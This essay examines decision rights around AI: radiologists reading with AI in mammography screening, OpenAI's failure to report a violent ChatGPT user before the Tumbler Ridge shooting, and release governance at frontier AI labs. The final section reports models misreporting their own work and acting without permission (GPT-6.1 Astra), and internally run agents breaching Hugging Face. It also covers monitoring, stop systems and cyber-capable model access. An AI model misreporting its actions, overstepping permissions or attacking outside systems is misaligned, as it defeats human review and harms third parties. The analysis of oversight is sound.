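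The procedure probably helped as well. Every radiologist followed the same rules about who read what, 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and a reader who was unsure could call a meeting. But independence between the two readers can't explain the result, because in this region the second reader sees the first reader's assessment, both in ordinary screening and in the trial, and 92 per cent of the AI group had only one reader.

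Feedback may also have helped radiologists find more cancers. Screening with AI found 20 per cent more cancers than screening without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29 per cent more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software, perhaps because they saw the results of further tests on recalled women. The increase could also be due to chance, as only about 150 of the cancers came from the last part of the trial.

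### Whether the radiologist or the AI goes first

MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's risk score before they looked at the image, but they had to read the image once before they could see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists could see the AI's suggested rating when they gave their own, and they could accept it without any work.

In an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading the images. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), images above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected them. The AI could therefore escalate a case without influencing anyone's first reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus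 AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval of 0 to 9 per cent.

That is a much smaller gain than MASAI's 29 per cent, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that showing radiologists the AI's findings while they read may be one reason. The studies also used different software, so nobody can tell how much the order contributed. Finding out would require a trial that randomly varied only the order.

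Reading a mammogram before seeing the AI's output doesn't fully protect a reviewer's judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms on their own and then reconsidered with AI. They changed ratings about as often because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked as because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they became surer mainly because they trusted the AI, not because they had found anything new in the image.

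Recording the radiologist's opinion before showing the AI's also lets a hospital see which decisions the AI changed and compare them with later diagnoses to learn whether the changes were improvements. If the radiologist records an opinion only after seeing the AI's, the hospital cannot separate the radiologist's own judgment from the AI's influence. Recording the opinion first takes extra time, but this matters less for mammograms, which a radiologist reads in about a minute, than for long case files.

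### Other hospitals and lasting skills

All the MASAI readings took place at one centre in Malmö, with one make of scanner, one software version and mostly experienced radiologists. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a US radiologist doubted that the results would apply in the United States, where usually only one person reads each mammogram. Sorting images between one reader and two would save no reading work there, though AI might still help that one reader find more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study with single reading, in which readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. The rate with AI was 13.8 per cent higher and recalls did not change significantly, but the study did not randomly assign women to a method.

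Software updates can also change the queue. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of an AI model on past Norwegian mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave that score to 93.5 per cent. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 hardly differed between the two. The newer version would probably make single reading of the lower scores safer, but a hospital would still have to check how many images the new version sends to a second reader.

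Results from mammography are a poor guide to less structured medical work. A physician reviewing a list of possible diagnoses has to judge the whole argument, which is a broader task than a radiologist's check of a marked spot. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with AI. Physicians in that trial scored 76 per cent with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

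A larger trial of AI-supported screening is under way in Britain. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (2026), nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years to test whether most images need only one specialist with AI instead of two. Because it covers so many sites, the trial should show how much the result depends on a particular group of radiologists.

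MASAI can't show whether radiologists lose skill when they rely on AI, because the trial lasted only 20 months and they kept reading images randomly assigned to be read without AI throughout. The worry comes partly from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

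If a screening programme used AI for every woman, its radiologists would lose that practice at reading without AI and would read far fewer images in total. The programme could set aside a small random share of mammograms for ordinary double reading without AI. This would use up some of the time saved, but it would keep radiologists in practice and show whether their unaided detection rate was falling.

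## Reporting violent ChatGPT users to the police

In June 2025, some OpenAI employees who had read a ChatGPT user's messages about gun violence reportedly urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user to the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

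A US court is now hearing claims that OpenAI should have warned the police. The claims depend partly on who inside the company had the power to escalate.

### The decision in June 2025

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report about a user who described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some saw signs of possible real violence. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that the activity did not meet the company's threshold for reporting a user to the police, which is a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

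Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI explained how it had handled the user's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human review. Reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the rules, but found no "credible and imminent planning".

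A threat can be credible without being imminent, and OpenAI's rule required both before staff could call the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people, but the attack came eight months later, which is hard to call imminent even in hindsight. The employees who wanted to call the police and the managers who refused may therefore both have read the messages correctly. If so, the fault was in requiring a threat to be imminent as well as credible.

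According to Law360 Canada's *OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Canada's rules on AI did not require OpenAI to report the user to the police.

The user got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police released her name. By banning her without telling anyone, the company lost track of someone it had already judged to be misusing ChatGPT for violence.

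### From automated flag to police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the queue as it worked after the attack. The queue may have had fewer stages in June 2025.

| Stage | Who acts | Possible outcomes | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms | A flag on a conversation or account | Number of flags, thresholds |
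| First review | Trained staff | Dismissal, a ban, or more detailed review | Number of reviewers, time per case |
| Investigation | Staff, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | A risk assessment against set criteria | The criteria, how much weight the experts' advice carries |
| Referral | "We" | A report to the police, or none | Who decides, and what happens if a reviewer disagrees |

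Reviewers have limited access to private conversations, view them in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. OpenAI also expects them to consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, which conflicts with limiting their access. A reviewer can't tell a novelist from someone planning an attack by the flagged message alone, but opening the whole account also reveals details of the user's health, marriage and job. Most people whose accounts reach a reviewer have done nothing dangerous, as is usually the case when a filter screens for something rare.

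One solution is to widen access in stages, so that the first reviewer sees one conversation and only an investigator can open the account's history. OpenAI may well do this, since it says the investigation adds context, but the statement describes only the steps in the queue, not what each role can open.

Users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans. The statement doesn't promise to tell users when OpenAI reports them to the police, and there is a good reason not to tell them during an investigation. But without that notice, a person whom OpenAI reports by mistake may have no chance to explain until the police arrive.

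### Who could recommend and who could decide

Some employees reportedly recommended a report to the police, but it is unclear whether any of them could have made one without permission. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* summarises an earlier company description, in which a human reviewer who finds an imminent threat can report it to the police. Read literally, this means reviewers don't need permission, but the Wall Street Journal's account, in which staff had to persuade senior managers, suggests they do.

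The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the NPR report *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The complaints filed in September also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified the decision. At least one complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove from their own knowledge. Lehane is not a defendant.

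Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He also denied that political or public relations factors played a role. He said the investigators and the legal department, who report to him, set and apply the standards for referrals. He doesn't name the person who decided this case in the statement as Bond quotes it.

HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at OpenAI, later told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls. The article is a news aggregator's retelling and gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge attack, so it may not report his words accurately. Even if it does, he may have been describing the current process.

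So the public record doesn't establish who refused the report, what reasons they gave, or whether they read the messages themselves or a summary.

### Changes since the attack

OpenAI's criteria no longer require a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds that trigger a flag.

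OpenAI seems to have made some of these changes before the attack. O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 dates the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago". If OpenAI had already relaxed the criteria by the winter, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned for violence but not reported, and this account might have come up again before February. The letter doesn't mention such a check. It would take little work compared with reviewing new flags, because staff have already read the cases and only the rule has changed.

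Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge*.

In October 2026 OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that it may pause an account after several such chats, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's other alerts to parents, about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, often came late or not at all, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

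Ending a chat stops ChatGPT from contributing to a plan, but it doesn't warn anybody. The user can also continue elsewhere, as the user in this case did with a second account.

### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The provincial government and the school district have since filed their own claims, and Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) puts the total at 41.

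On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in Northern California to dismiss the suits. According to Infobae, they argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers chatbot conversations and that they had no duty to warn the police. They also argued that the law on defective products doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it is a changing online service. They added that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The first period runs well past the June ban, so these figures presumably include the second account.

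OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full history under seal, saying its release could harm the police investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages containing over 29,000 messages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. (The larger total may include ChatGPT's replies.) The Government of British Columbia refers to explicit threats in the history, while OpenAI found no credible and imminent planning. Outsiders can't judge the decision without reading at least what the reviewers read.

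On 17 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia and a request from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to open the records. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI should have made a report.

OpenAI has also asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review a September order from the province's privacy commissioner requiring the company to produce documents about its policies and the user's interactions with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner's investigation concerns how OpenAI used personal information, including whether ChatGPT's responses could influence behaviour, so it might not reveal who made the referral decision.

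### Missed attackers and harmless users

A company that reports too few users will miss attackers, but reporting too many sends police to the homes of people who were writing fiction, venting anger or describing thoughts that frightened them. Some of them might have been looking for help, and people who hear about the reports may decide not to confide in a chatbot or anyone else.

A rough comparison shows how far apart these two concerns can pull. Let $p$ be the chance that a user will attack, $s$ the chance that a report prevents it, $L$ the harm of an attack, and $h$ the harm of reporting someone harmless, including the effect on other people's willingness to seek help. A report is worthwhile when

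$$p \times s \times L > (1-p) \times h$$

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken report, and a report prevents one attack in ten. The company should then report anyone with more than about a 1 per cent chance of attacking. Few people would call a 1 per cent risk credible and imminent, which suggests that OpenAI's old threshold was too strict. But of every 100 people reported with a 1 per cent chance of attacking, 99 would be harmless. If a mistaken report did ten times as much harm, for example by leading to weeks in jail, the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack this precisely from a conversation, so choosing a threshold is largely a judgement about how much harm to the innocent is acceptable.

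The only published count of violence referrals covers July to September 2026, when OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), or about two a day. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI reported roughly one user in a million or fewer. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country, type of threat or result. OpenAI also hasn't said how many accounts it flagged or banned for violence, so outsiders can't calculate what share of reviewed cases it refers.

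OpenAI publishes more about child safety. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times its recent rate of violence referrals. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and NCMEC passes the reports on to the police. Reviewers need less discretion in these cases because possessing the material is itself a crime, whereas a violent conversation is usually legal.

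OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases to show that its referrals disrupt violence. In one, a farmer in Brazil had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo writes that the man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that investigators received only his side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies.

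The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have jailed a man for 54 days over something he would never have done. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can tell which. The public does find out about attackers whom companies failed to report, so public pressure will tend to push companies to report more users, whether or not the extra reports do any good. Given the lawyer's complaint, the police should also receive the whole conversation if OpenAI's reviewers judge the whole conversation.

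OpenAI has promised a report on violence prevention every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including referral counts. To help outsiders judge the process, the reports would need to include the number of accounts at each stage, how often the company rejected a referral that reviewers had recommended, and what the police later concluded.

### Three ways to assign the decision

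Leadership could keep the final decision. Senior managers and lawyers know what local law allows and can apply one standard across countries. But they are further from the evidence, and reports can make users trust the company less. Even if Kwon is right that public relations played no part in 2025, a process that allows it to play one will be hard to defend after the next attack.

Alternatively, trained reviewers could refer cases on their own authority. They have read the messages and can act within minutes. The power would have to belong to the reviewer assigned to the case, however, and not to everyone who takes part in the discussion. If each of a dozen people independently favoured reporting 10 per cent of harmless users, the chance that at least one of them would report a given harmless user is

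$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%$$

Colleagues who read the same messages would agree more often than this assumes, but the most anxious of them would still set the threshold for reporting a user.

Or leadership could decide, with an independent second decision whenever the reviewer objects to a refusal. To compare the three designs, take an invented set of 1,000 investigated accounts, ten of which belong to dangerous users. Reviewers recommend a report for 80 per cent of the dangerous users and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Leaders accept 60 per cent of the correct recommendations and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones. The second decider is exactly as good as the leaders but doesn't know their reasons. With a right to object, a dangerous user's chance of being reported is

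$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 0.4) = 67.2\%$$

| Design | Dangerous users reported, out of 10 | Harmless users reported, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership decides | About 5 | About 20 |
| Objection leads to a second decision | About 7 | About 36 |
| Reviewer decides | 8 | 99 |

Adding the right to object leads to about eight mistaken reports for each additional dangerous user reported. Going from there to full authority for reviewers leads to about 50. The gap could be smaller with other numbers, and it depends on leaders being better than chance at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If leaders rejected reports mainly to avoid bad publicity, they would only be discarding recommendations at random, and letting reviewers decide would look much better.

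The second decision seems the best of the three designs, but it helps only if it is independent. The person making it should read the messages, not the managers' summary, and should not report to whoever made the first decision or to anyone responsible for public relations. That person should have a deadline of hours, and if they miss it, the reviewer's recommendation should take effect. The company should record each objection and its outcome. Employees who challenge the release of a new model need similar protection, although they usually have more time.

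The second decider could also be outside the company. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that only people who profit from these safety systems are examining them, and he wants an independent authority. An outside body could screen reports before they reach the police, much as NCMEC receives reports of child abuse material, and apply the same standard to every chatbot company. But strangers at another organisation would then read private conversations.

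Different roles alone might not have changed the result in Tumbler Ridge. Some employees disagreed with the refusal, so an objection would probably have led to a second decision. But an independent person who applied the old threshold faithfully could have concluded that no attack was imminent. Even if the user had been reported, the police might have visited and found no grounds to act. The looser criteria probably matter more here than who applies them, though a right to object would have shown OpenAI sooner that its investigators found the rule too strict.

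### A therapist's duty to warn

The plaintiffs compare OpenAI with a psychotherapist. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A patient at a university hospital had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police on his own authority. Officers held the man briefly and released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered that no one take further steps to detain him. Nobody warned the woman, and the patient killed her two months later.

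In suits over a Canadian shooting, OpenAI argues that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*; Infobae). It also denies a duty to warn in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

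The comparison with therapists is imperfect. A therapist has met the patient, can ask questions and has usually trained for years. An OpenAI reviewer reads text from a stranger and may not know whether the name on the account is real. But the reviewer has an exact record of what the user wrote and can ask colleagues for a second opinion the same day. Unlike a therapist, OpenAI can also search every conversation on its service for signs of violence. Because it has chosen to search, it has a weaker argument that it shouldn't have to act on what it finds.

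Applying the therapists' rule to OpenAI might not have required a report in this case. California later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If OpenAI is right that the messages never mentioned the school, and if they named no one else, they probably would not have met that test. OpenAI says it has no such legal duty, but its current criteria are broader than the therapists' rule because they don't require a named target.

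A therapist's duty also falls on the person who hears the threat. If a legislature gave reviewers at AI companies a similar duty, managers could no longer simply overrule them. But reviewers who feared being sued for staying silent would probably report many more harmless people, unless the law also protected reviewers who decided carefully but were wrong.

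## Release decisions at AI companies

Before an AI company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. That person approves a whole product at once, and a mistake can affect hundreds of millions of users. They usually have more time than a radiologist or a call screener, and expert staff to advise them. Inattention is therefore probably a smaller danger than self-interest, because the decision-maker works for the company that would profit from the release.

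### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the roles in detail. It covers three kinds of capability that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each category, a model can reach a High or a Critical level. At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development.

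OpenAI staff first test the model and submit a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

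The advisory group has no veto, and leadership can decide without it so that the group can't "filibuster" a release. Leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, requires the company to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If one of those conditions occurs, staff have a specific reason to reopen the decision.

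According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's Risk Reports assess both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already create. If Anthropic decides to release a model partly because the marginal risk is low, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve before the release. The Trust is a separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

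Releases justified by marginal risk deserve the extra approval because every company can make the same argument. If each releases a dangerous model on the grounds that its rivals already have, the total risk keeps rising even though no single release seems to add much. OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, but it doesn't need the board's approval beforehand.

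To argue that severe risks are acceptably low, Google DeepMind uses a safety case, which people outside the project can assess. Google DeepMind (2025) stated that the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the case before general release. The company has since added a governance section in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. On its overview page, *Frontier Safety*, the company promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to Google.

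| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what advises | Safety Advisory Group | Risk Report | Safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | The company, with board and Trust approval if it relies on marginal risk | A corporate governance body (2025 version) |
| Who can overrule | Board | Board or Trust, by withholding that approval | – |
| Who outside is told | The public, about major releases; authorities, about reportable incidents | The public, through Risk Reports; outside reviewers | External parties, where required or appropriate |
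| What staff can do | Report a concern; request a summary of the advice | Report anonymously (earlier version) | – |

(A dash marks a point that the sources named above leave open.)

### What staff can do about a broken rule

Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to correct confirmed violations. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. Employees need to know what the group recommended to tell whether leadership ignored it.

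An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to a process for anonymous reports from staff. Anonymity protects people from retaliation, but less so when only three or four people knew the reported fact.

Under OpenAI's framework, a report doesn't delay the release. If an engineer objects two days before a launch, the investigation may finish after millions of people have started using the model. The advisory group's chair makes any final decisions for the group, and the framework doesn't require the chair to pass on a minority view. OpenAI could modestly improve the process by sending any group member's written dissent to the board committee and holding the release until the committee has answered it. A similar right to object might have helped the reviewers who wanted to report a violent ChatGPT user to the police. Delay would do less harm here than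 in that case, because a release can usually wait a few days.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October. The confirmation came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has introduced new models in the past.

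Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* summarises the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what people want. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

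Both faults undermine human review. A permission prompt has no effect if the agent acts without asking, and a person who checks the work afterwards may rely on the agent's account of it.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness. Greater persistence may explain both this improvement and one of the model's faults, since a more persistent model has more opportunities to exceed its instructions.

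The published accounts don't identify who made the decision. Jain explained it, but *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes it only to OpenAI. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made it. OpenAI's later description of its procedures, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. That wording doesn't establish whether either body considered this model. The press accounts also give no test scores or pass mark, so readers can't judge how far the model fell short.

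The framework's three categories don't include dishonesty about finished work, and OpenAI explained the refusal by its general standards for safety and alignment. But the framework may also have required the refusal. One way OpenAI can show that a dangerously capable model is safe to release is by showing that it reliably follows instructions. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. If its successor was at least as capable, which seems likely, worse results on staying within instructions would have weakened the argument for releasing it.

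OpenAI cancelled a planned launch, which is evidence that its safety staff can affect a release. However, the company had less to lose than it might have. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and that more were on the way. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after a series of safety incidents, so releasing a model with known faults could have damaged its reputation. A refusal to release a model when a rival was ahead and there was no outside scrutiny would be stronger evidence that the process works.

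### The July incident and the power to stop

A release decision cannot prevent harm that a model causes during earlier internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during internal cybersecurity tests. These tests did not require anyone to approve a public release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, with reduced safeguards.

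The incident raised the question of whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project both said the model seemed to have reached the Critical level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards. If the critics are right, a model reached the most serious level without anyone formally deciding that it had. But they were judging from public accounts, and the framework leaves the decision to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

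The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, then moved to contain them, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of that report. OpenAI ran the agents and presumably could have stopped them at any time, but it began containment nine days after the attack started and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

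OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which its *Safety* page dates to 9 November. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. That is a sensible design, but OpenAI didn't know there was anything to stop for most of the nine days in July.

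Better monitoring addresses that delay more directly. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing cost of this monitoring at about 20 per cent. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

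The company has also added approvals before public release. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would require a decision while the model is still changing, when evidence about its behaviour is less settled but stopping is cheaper.

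### Who may use the cyber functions

A company can approve a model for release without giving every user all of its capabilities. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

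OpenAI apparently had not finished its rules for Critical models when it gave Astra that rating. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework on 18 August, two weeks before it rated Astra.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that access began with selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for authorised security work, and would extend to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. Researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. They also used it to develop working attacks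 on 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. Defenders need to find such flaws to fix them, but attackers could use the same results to break in. OpenAI therefore can't tell good uses from bad by the request alone and has to consider who is asking.

OpenAI applies role-based access control to customers, acting as the administrator who assigns the role of approved Daybreak Red customer. The Preparedness Framework lists ways to check whether a customer is trustworthy, including identity verification, an established business relationship and measures to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI can also limit how much a customer uses the model, or widen access gradually while watching for abuse.

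A separate model is also harder to get past than a refusal, just as a database permission is harder for an agent to get past than an instruction. A user may find wording that gets around the public version's refusals, but can't reach GPT-6 Cyber without an approved customer's credentials. OpenAI still needs the refusals, because releasing a separate model doesn't remove the capability from the public one.

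Checking customers when they join isn't enough either. Suppose OpenAI approves 1,000 organisations, each with 20 people who use the model, and one person in 10,000 would misuse it. The chance that at least one of the 20,000 users would do so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

OpenAI would therefore have to monitor use after granting access, and ideally limit each customer to systems the customer has permission to test. Because OpenAI sells this access, it loses revenue when it rejects an applicant, so an outside check on a sample of approvals would be worthwhile, especially as the tier grows.

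### How independent the approvers are

Separation of duties requires a second person, but that person is a weak check if the first one appoints them. OpenAI's chief executive, or leaders acting on their behalf, can appoint the advisory group, decline to reappoint its members and overrule their recommendations. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI's framework also didn't identify the group's members in April 2025, so outsiders couldn't check what other interests the members had in a launch.

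OpenAI's board committee is better placed. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in 2024, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, was no longer on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points to a condition that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when OpenAI restructured. The condition requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This gives a director a strong reply to a colleague who argues that a delay would hurt the share price. But the condition is hard to enforce, because a director can usually find a mission-related reason to release a useful product.

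OpenAI's board may review a decision, but the framework doesn't require it to. If the board does nothing, the chief executive's approval stands. In review-queue terms, the board's check fails open. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk fails closed, because the release can't go ahead without the board and the Trust. The difference could be large. Suppose executives wrongly approve ten unsafe models, and the board recognises half of the unsafe models it examines. If it examines three of the ten decisions, it stops one or two of these models. If it has to examine all ten, it stops five.

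OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but that doesn't undo any harm users have already done with it. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, nobody can recall the copies. A company should therefore need its board's approval before it publishes weights.

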